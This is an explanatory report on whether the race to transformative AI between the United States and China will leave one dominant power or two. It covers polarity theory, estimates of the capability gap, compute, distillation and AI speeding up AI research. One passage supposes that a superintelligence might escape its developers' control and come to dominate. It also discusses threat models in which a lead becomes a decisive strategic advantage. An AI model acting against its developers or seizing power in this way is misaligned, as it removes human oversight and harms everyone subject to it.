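# Bipolar and unipolar outcomes in the race to transformative AI: how the US-China framing shapes the choices of labs and governments

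## What unipolar and bipolar mean when the power is AI

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, and many executives and officials, above all in the United States, describe the two countries as rivals in a race to transformative AI. Transformative AI would change the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It could be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than humans in nearly every field. If such systems bring power over other countries, the number of actors that hold them matters. In a unipolar outcome, one state, coalition or company holds AI power that no rival can check. In a bipolar outcome, two actors, here the United States and China, hold comparable AI power, well ahead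 of everyone else.

### Polarity before AI

"Unipolar" and "bipolar" are terms from international relations, where polarity means the number of actors with enough power that no other can dictate to them. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a paper from the Stimson Center in Washington, gives the standard examples: the United States after 1991 for a unipolar system, the Cold War for a bipolar one, and Europe before the First World War for a multipolar one, with three or more powers of similar rank. Some scholars call a system unipolar when one state holds half of all power resources and bipolar when two states hold half between them. Most rely on judgement instead, and they can disagree, as when three analyses of the year 1919 reached three different answers.

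Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded the neorealist school of thought, made the best-known argument for two poles. His *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) starts from anarchy, meaning that no central authority stands above states. Leaders can misjudge who will oppose them when there are five great powers, as Germany's did before both world wars, but when there are only two, "who is a danger to whom is never in doubt". Two powers are prone to overreact to each other, but Waltz thought this a lesser evil than misjudgment, since at worst it wastes money on arms and perhaps leads to limited wars.

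*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argued that a world with a single dominant power was both durable and peaceful. No state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so states no longer competed for world leadership, an old source of great-power conflict. The United States also had the means and the motive to keep local quarrels in check, and weaker states had reason to side with it as long as they had too much to lose by opposing it. *Unrest Assured* (Monteiro, 2011), a reply, agreed that great powers do not fight each other when there is only one, but it counted thirteen years in which the United States was at war during the twenty-two years after the Cold War ended.

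Neither theory fully applies to AI. Waltz's two powers could see the threat they faced. Waltz (2000) later argued that uncertainty about who is stronger grows with the number of powers, which should favour a world of two. AI weakens that advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what a model can do are imprecise, so two rivals may disagree widely about which is ahead. Waltz also thought it helped that the American and Soviet economies had little to do with each other. The United States and China, by contrast, draw on a common pool of researchers, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status the two governments dispute.

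Wohlforth's argument has a different problem. The peace he described depended on the choices of states that the strongest state could not control, so it is weak evidence about a world in which one state controls the rest. Monteiro distinguished the two cases. In a unipolar system, he wrote, the strongest state still cannot control everyone else. China, Russia and the other nuclear powers could deter the United States even at the height of its lead. A state that could control the external behaviour of all others would be a hegemon in a hierarchy, and Monteiro expected his own theory to stop applying there. People who worry about a unipolar outcome in AI usually have something like this hierarchy in mind. Rendall and colleagues, for instance, write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn anarchy into hierarchy.

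### The singleton

The extreme case of a unipolar outcome is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one agency at the top that makes the final decisions. This agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The definition covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself.

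The alternative is the multipolar case, a world with many independent agencies at the top. Bostrom compared the two mainly by how they handle coordination problems. A singleton could end arms races, because it would have no rivals. It could also stop one state or group from using a technological lead to harm everyone else. He weighed these benefits against the danger of relying on a single agency. When a state goes wrong today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. None of these correctives would work in a bad singleton, and surveillance technology might make it permanent.

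Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. In one route he described, a single agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and could then use its technology to prevent others from catching up. Later writers call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it is large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

A singleton and a unipolar outcome are different things. Polarity is the number of actors that hold power, while Bostrom's definition of a singleton depends on whether anyone can make decisions that bind everybody. If the United States and China set up a joint body that could enforce its rules on the whole world, including themselves, the result would be a singleton even though neither country had won. Two rivals without such a body would still face most of the coordination problems Bostrom lists.

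### What makes a pole, and who could be one

Waltz held that no state can be a great power if others vastly outmatch it in any one element of power, whether military, economic or technical. A similar test for AI would compare countries on compute, models, the researchers who design them, the energy that powers data centres, and adoption. Governments watch compute most closely, meaning the chips and computing capacity that train and run AI models. Adoption matters because a strong model adds little to national power until firms, public services and armed forces use it.

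These elements differ in how easily a rival can deny or copy them, and much of the policy debate concerns that difference. Chips are physical objects made by a concentrated industry, so governments can restrict them through export controls, which limit sales of chips, chipmaking tools or AI models abroad. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found several proposals that would treat the chip supply much as arms-control regimes treat fissile material. Models are harder to keep from rivals. Through distillation, a developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gain part of its ability at lower cost. Once a company releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, compares the effect to a rubber band, with openly available models repeatedly closing the gap to the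 frontier within months. In its account, frontier models, compute and talent decide the contest for global dominance, but most other countries can obtain AI good enough for their purposes without building a frontier model.

A pole can include more than one state. American strength in compute depends on factories in Taiwan, so it belongs in part to a coalition. Companies are harder to classify. A handful of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, do the work that governments did for nuclear physics and the early internet. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares the US government's $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with private AI investment of more than $109 billion in 2024. In *The AI Balance of Power*, published in May 2026, he calls the labs "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right". They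 understand the technology better than their regulators do, and in a dispute over tax or content rules they could cut off a weaker state's access to models or computing capacity.

No lab is a pole today by Waltz's test, though. Labs have models, compute and talent but no army or territory, and they operate under the laws of states that have both. Segal's own example shows that the relationship between labs and the state is unsettled, since the government could punish a company whose product it still needed. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk after the two fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran.

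Superintelligence could change that ranking. Segal expects that a lab with such a system could launch cyberattacks or devise new weapons to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, go further and consider a world in which one country, one company or even one person holds almost all power. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence might itself end up on top of the hierarchy under loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. In that case, the country that won the race could be left with no power.

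### The present, the future and the race framing

Arguments about a US-China race often conflate how AI power is distributed now, how it will be distributed once transformative AI exists, and the habit of calling the competition a race. Evidence about one does not necessarily settle questions about the others.

Segal describes the AI world as "currently bipolar", but he also reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. By the half-share rule that some scholars of polarity use, those figures describe a unipolar world. Calling it bipolar means giving weight to other things, such as China's models, its research talent and its programme for moving civilian technology into the armed forces, or to China's lead over whichever country comes third.

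Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, has published the main case for expecting more poles than two. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, argues from four trends:

- Defence spending is feeding new AI industries in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Ukraine.
- American AI companies are drawing closer to the American military, which makes foreign customers wary of depending on them.
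- Governments increasingly want AI that they control themselves.
- Investors have begun to doubt that frontier spending will pay off, after large American companies put more than $300 billion into infrastructure in 2025 alone.

Bego expects that attention would shift to cheaper open models if investors pulled back. She describes three parallel races to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy, and to develop new applications. China and smaller countries are better placed in diffusion and application than at the frontier.

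Bego agrees with Segal that the United States and China are firmly ahead in frontier AI. Her forecast, which she calls speculative, is about who will sell and use AI, and many suppliers would not by themselves make the world multipolar. A country whose drone industry runs on an American model is still exposed to an American decision to withdraw it. Open-weight models reduce that dependence, because nobody can take back a file that others have already downloaded, but the developer can keep the next version to itself. Middle powers, meaning countries with real resources and influence that can't match US or Chinese AI alone, hope to build an advantage in some part of the industry. Segal thinks they may never catch up if frontier models keep requiring enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital, and if AI starts to speed up its own development.

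AI is also only one part of a state's power, so power in AI could be bipolar even if the wider distribution of power is not. The Stimson Center's paper, which looked at economic and military indicators, concluded that the world as a whole is moving towards "unbalanced multipolarity", with a few states in front and a growing group of capable middle powers behind them.

How power will be distributed after transformative AI depends on facts nobody yet knows. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman set out the main unknowns in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Progress may lead to superintelligence, or it may be slower and more uneven. Rivals may copy breakthroughs quickly, or catching up may become slower and more expensive. China may be trying to win at the frontier, or, as Sullivan and Feldman report other observers saying,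 it may be concentrating on putting existing AI to use while distilling American advances as they appear. Treating these as yes-or-no questions gives eight possible worlds, and a bipolar present is compatible with all of them. Quick copying would tend to keep the two leaders close and let others join them. If AI accelerates its own development and copying is hard, the process that leaves middle powers behind could also leave one of the two leaders behind.

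The race framing describes AI development as a contest that either the United States or China will win and the other will lose. President Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, disputes this framing in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He does see a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) adds that a narrative about two countries may misrepresent where AI capabilities lie and leaves out the strategies of third countries.

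The arms race framing can have effects even if it is wrong. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal analysis, treats it as a political tool that officials and AI firms use against regulation, whether or not it is accurate. Waltz's account of the security dilemma suggests how the framing could become true. When a state arms for its own defence, its neighbour sees a threat and responds, and the response confirms the first state's belief that it had reason to worry. If Washington speeds up because it believes Beijing is racing, Beijing has grounds to speed up too, and the belief looks correct in hindsight even if it was false when Washington acted on it. Evidence of a race in 2026 therefore cannot show that there was one in 2023. This feedback is also why Rendall and colleagues, who think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, urge the United States not to provoke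 the race it fears.

### Why scholars avoid "arms race"

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although public discussion often invokes the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the economy and society, whereas a nuclear weapon is a narrow class of military equipment. A model that finds new drugs is useful to the country that owns it whatever its rival has, and may benefit the rival too, while a warhead is worth having mostly because of what it does to an adversary. Private companies also do far more of the work than they did in nuclear weapons programmes, and outsiders find AI harder to detect than missiles or enrichment plants.

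Many authors therefore write of a "technology race". Some look to other precedents, such as the space race, in which prestige drove much of the spending, or firms competing for a patent, where the first gets a special reward. The scholars Hatz reviewed make an exception for military AI, because a technology race can contain an arms race in autonomous weapons or cyberattack tools.

The objection is persuasive for AI as most people use it now, since both countries can gain at once. It has less force if superintelligence would let one state disarm or coerce all the others, because the lead itself would then serve as a weapon. Rendall and colleagues, who have that possibility in mind, write of an "AI arms race" without qualifying the term.

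## The size of the US-China gap and what China is aiming at

The race framing assumes that the United States and China are close in AI capability and that both are pursuing the same goal. The first assumption is easier to check because several organisations estimate how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Their 2026 estimates range from under two months to about eight, and much of that spread comes from the choice of tests.

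### How many months behind

A lag in months normally means the time since the best American model reached the level that the best Chinese model has now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates it from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. On that index, every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025, when the data stop, came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, forecast that China would probably match American models that year, but these data count against that.

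The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI uses a statistical method from school exams, in which a model with ability *a* has a 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)) chance of solving a task with difficulty *d*. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then rescales ability so that a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about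 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. The two figures are compatible because DeepSeek and CAISI used different benchmarks. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, so neither had much room left to improve. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Unpublished tests are the better guide to general ability because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen.

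Neither DeepSeek nor CAISI is neutral. DeepSeek sells the model. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, calls the centre a key element in its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and the White House directs CAISI in its AI plan to evaluate Chinese models. In its favour, CAISI published its method and committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

Two Chinese releases in the summer of 2026 narrowed the gap. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model performed about as well overall as an American model from December 2025, and about as well on cyber tasks as one from February 2026. In July another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's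 commanding lead was gone.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) checked that verdict against two indexes. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind the US frontier on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was about five months behind on Epoch's broader index, based on preliminary scores.

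| Who measured | Chinese model | When | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available at each date | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek, as CAISI reads its figures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | About 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 overall, 4 on cyber |
| scaling01, Epoch's index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
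| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, but none covered cyberattacks, the ability that matters most directly to a rival state. British and American government testers measured that ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can already break into small, badly defended systems by itself. In a separate test on 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

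News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Stanford report that put Anthropic's top model 2.7 percent ahead of DeepSeek's early in the year. Bloomberg's research arm measured a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures are hard to compare and even harder to convert into months of lead. When a benchmark is nearly solved, even a large difference in ability changes the score by only a few points.

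A lag can also be measured forwards, as the time China will need to reach today's American level. This figure equals the backward one if both countries improve at the same steady pace, and is longer if the leader improves faster. On scaling01's trend lines for Epoch's index, the backward lag was six months in July, but Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026. Another weakness of these estimates is that they compare public release dates, so they miss whatever either side keeps in-house. Anthropic's staff, for example, had been using a version of Mythos since February.

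How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is progressing. By scaling01's estimate, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a country with an eight-month lead would have AI that can complete tasks four times as long as its rival's can.

The July figures probably understate the gap at the end of 2026. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in late November that Chinese developers had been quiet for more than three months (*憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到*, 2026). It did not expect Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.4, to overtake the leading American models, and attributed this to shortages of funding and compute.

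### Chips, energy and robots

The two countries are much further apart in compute. Segal reports that the United States had five times China's share of chip-cluster performance in May 2025, and Osmonbekov cites a White House report with a similar American share, 74 percent of the world's compute. The gap in notable models is smaller. Segal counts 40 from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The gap between individual companies can be very large. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than Z.ai and its Chinese competitor MiniMax combined.

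The widest estimates of the gap concern chips that China makes itself. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an analysis of company roadmaps which projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Anthropic didn't produce either estimate, but it competes with Chinese labs and uses the figures to argue for stricter export controls, which it hopes would secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

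These ratios measure different things. Huawei's 4 percent is a ratio of one to 25 in new production, and it leaves out other chipmakers on both sides, including Google and Amazon. Segal's ratio of one to five covers clusters already running. China does better on that measure because its companies also use American chips, some bought legally and some smuggled. They also rent chips in data centres abroad. The production figure is therefore the better guide to what China could do if it were cut off from American chips completely, while the cluster figure is the better guide to what it has been able to do so far.

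China can build models only months behind the best American ones with a fifth of the compute, partly because training the best model takes only part of a country's chips. The rest run experiments and serve users, and China's shortage limits it more there. If two countries had equally good models, the one with more chips could run more AI workers or run them faster. RAND has similarly argued that the American advantage lies in total compute more than in the ranking of individual models. If AI power comes from millions of copies working in laboratories, companies and armed forces, comparing only the best models understates the gap between the two countries.

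China leads in other inputs. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and Anthropic counts abundant, cheap energy among the strengths of Chinese labs, along with talent and data. Cheap power can partly make up for less efficient chips, but not for a shortage of chips. The two countries are hard to rank on talent. Segal says China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented.

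Robotics favours China more clearly. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in American ones. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements and depend little on modern AI. But a country with many automated factories, and the engineers and suppliers to run them, has more places to use AI.

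### How distillation and open weights narrow the gap

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 case of distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model from the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Distillation appeals to a lab with few chips because the lab can pay for a difficult answer once and train on it many times.

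People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of buying bulk subscriptions to American models and training on their output. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

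There is good evidence that Chinese labs also save compute through their own ingenuity. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each piece of a text with all the others and takes a lot of compute when texts are long. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, says Chinese labs found algorithms that make these calculations about ten times less complex. GLM-5.4, which came out in November, economizes on parameters. It passes information through the same group of layers several times, which gives it the depth of a larger network (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*).

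Events in autumn 2026 offer a rough test of the two explanations. American labs had become better at blocking distillation, and on 19 November a US rule restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a flagship with about three trillion parameters, partly because of the new safeguards. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The sources are anonymous and the companies may have other reasons for delay, but home-grown efficiency doesn't seem to have been enough to keep Z.ai on schedule.

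Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but will not easily put it ahead. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much of it would leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. This matters for proposals to slow AI development so that safety work can keep up, often called pacing. In a LessWrong post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own compute, talent and data from what it derives from the United States. They argue that people who want American labs to slow down should ask how a slowdown would change the gap. To the extent that Chinese labs learn from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the usual estimate that China is a few months behind exaggerates what it could achieve alone.

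Open weights narrow the gap between what the best labs have and what everyone else can use. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models, from any country, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies use them. In November 2026, The Record reported on an investigation by the Republican chairs of two US House committees ("US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen"). The investigation found that start-ups and large firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

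The chairs wanted restrictions, and a list of well-known users does not show how large the Chinese share is. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, says businesses still adopt Chinese open models less than closed ones. Both can be right if companies use the best closed models for hard problems and cheaper models for routine work. The measurement firm Larridin sees something like this among its clients, where Chinese models handle about three quarters of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the American price. But Chinese models are not always cheaper. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 cost less than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, but 41 percent more on one.

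Some Chinese labs may be growing less willing to share their models. Anthropic thinks they have begun to withhold their best ones, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 without its weights, though it promised to publish them after more safety work.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The strongest evidence that China is in the same race comes from its companies. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. He regarded AGI as certain and as only the beginning. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu promised more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI.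 Chinese labs have also built models of close to three trillion parameters, and a company that only wanted to apply existing AI would have little reason to use scarce compute that way.

But these are company plans, and Wu was also selling cloud services to an audience of customers. His $53 billion over three years is less than $18 billion a year, while Bego counts more than $300 billion from large American companies in 2025 alone. The head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at "20% or less", according to the newsletter TheWhiteBox. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025. That is too little to pay for a frontier programme on the American scale, though investors valued the company at $65 billion by July 2026.

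Anthropic describes the Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, and points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors. A 2017 plan gives this some support. In it the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But the plan is older than today's language models, and leading an industry is a different aim from reaching superintelligence first.

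The government's more recent programme, the State Council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025, calls for the use of AI across science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Its main targets are for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Anthropic would have reason to stress China's frontier ambitions, but it also reads AI+ and Beijing's interest in "embodied intelligence" (AI in robots and other machines) as efforts to spread AI through the economy and the state. The Reuters review found the same priority in documents on distillation, which officials encourage because the smaller models it produces are cheaper to run in factories.

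*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) objects to the race framing, and the objection rests on this difference between Washington's picture of China and China's published priorities. It can hold even if China cares about AI, because a government can invest heavily, want national champions and fear dependence on American technology without believing that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the others.

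Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Beijing's emphasis on diffusion to both constraints on the industry and the government's own policy focus. While chips are scarce, the two explanations predict much the same behaviour, but they differ on what China would do with more chips. It would build more applications if it concentrates on them because it thinks they matter most, but would return to competing at the frontier if it concentrates on them because it cannot compete there now.

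A shortage of compute explains much of the Chinese labs' behaviour. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese labs name lack of compute as a chief obstacle to better models, and that an executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying export-controlled American chips "huge, really huge". These statements suggest that the companies still want to build frontier models. The government's aims are less clear. A state determined to reach superintelligence first would probably gather its scarce chips in one project and stop its best labs from releasing open models. China's published plans spread the effort across the economy, and its companies have continued to release strong open models. The public record can't rule out a secret programme, but it contains much stronger evidence that Chinese companies are pursuing AGI than that the Chinese state is racing to reach it before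 the United States.

Anthropic is uneasy with the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won. It prefers to describe a continuing contest over the quality of models, their adoption at home, their sale abroad and political stability. On that description, China doesn't have to aim at superintelligence to be a serious rival, and a country six months behind at the frontier could still lead in using AI in factories and selling it abroad. Beijing's priorities could also change faster than its chip supply. If its leaders became convinced that superintelligence was near, or that Washington was about to get it, they would have a reason to concentrate their resources on one attempt to build it, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai already employ the people they would need.

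## How a lead in AI could become dominance

A lead of a few months would produce a unipolar outcome only if it grew into a decisive strategic advantage, which would take four steps. First, AI has to speed up AI research. Second, the leader's gains have to compound faster than its rival can copy them. Third, the leader has to use its better models to improve its weapons, cyber operations, industry and intelligence. Fourth, the resulting advantage has to be large enough to disarm or coerce a nuclear-armed rival before that rival catches up. If each step has a 70 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is only about 24 percent.

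The best-known version of the argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. It asserts that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes this. It uses Bostrom's standard for a decisive strategic advantage, which requires the ability to take over the whole world. A country could have the best AI, grow richer and win regional wars without meeting that standard.

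### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers improve AI by writing code and running experiments, and AI now does a good deal of this work. If each generation of models helps to produce the next one sooner, progress could keep accelerating, which theorists call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would be advancing over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

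By June 2026 Claude was writing 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to company figures reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement by comparing its choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. It reported that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

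The increase in code overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued in one of METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions this makes a researcher plausibly more than twice as productive, which is far less than eight times.

Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team also studied Anthropic from the inside, reviewing test results, computing use and staffing data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of it. On those figures,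 Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

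Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing to investors in autumn 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review.

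OpenAI's figures also show faster progress, but it is harder to tell whether AI caused it. The company's chief scientist published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

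A LessWrong user offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem, two years of human research took effect at once. Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Loss falling seven times as fast therefore does not mean that capability is growing seven times as fast.

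Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models. Labs could have made that change in how they build AI without AI doing any of the research.

AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic, and perhaps at other leading labs. This acceleration will sustain itself only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He writes that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, may be less than a year away on a simple extrapolation. Both he and Cotra call that extrapolation naive, since a year of data cannot show whether a trend will continue. Faster research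 also doesn't widen a lead if the follower's research speeds up equally.

### How a lead compounds

If effective capability doubles every *T* months in both countries and one country is *L* months behind, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*T*) times the follower's. A seven-month lead, the average gap up to the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI, can therefore be a small or large advantage in capability, depending on the pace of progress.

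| Doubling time (*T*) | Ratio with a 7-month lead | Ratio with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 | 2 |
| 6 months | 2.2 | 4 |
| 4 months | 3.4 | 8 |
| 2 months | 11 | 64 |

These doubling times are assumptions. The nearest measured equivalent is the four-month doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete, which The Next Web reports used to be seven months. But task length is only one aspect of capability, and a country with 11 times its rival's AI capability does not have 11 times its military power. It might not be able to force its rival to do anything.

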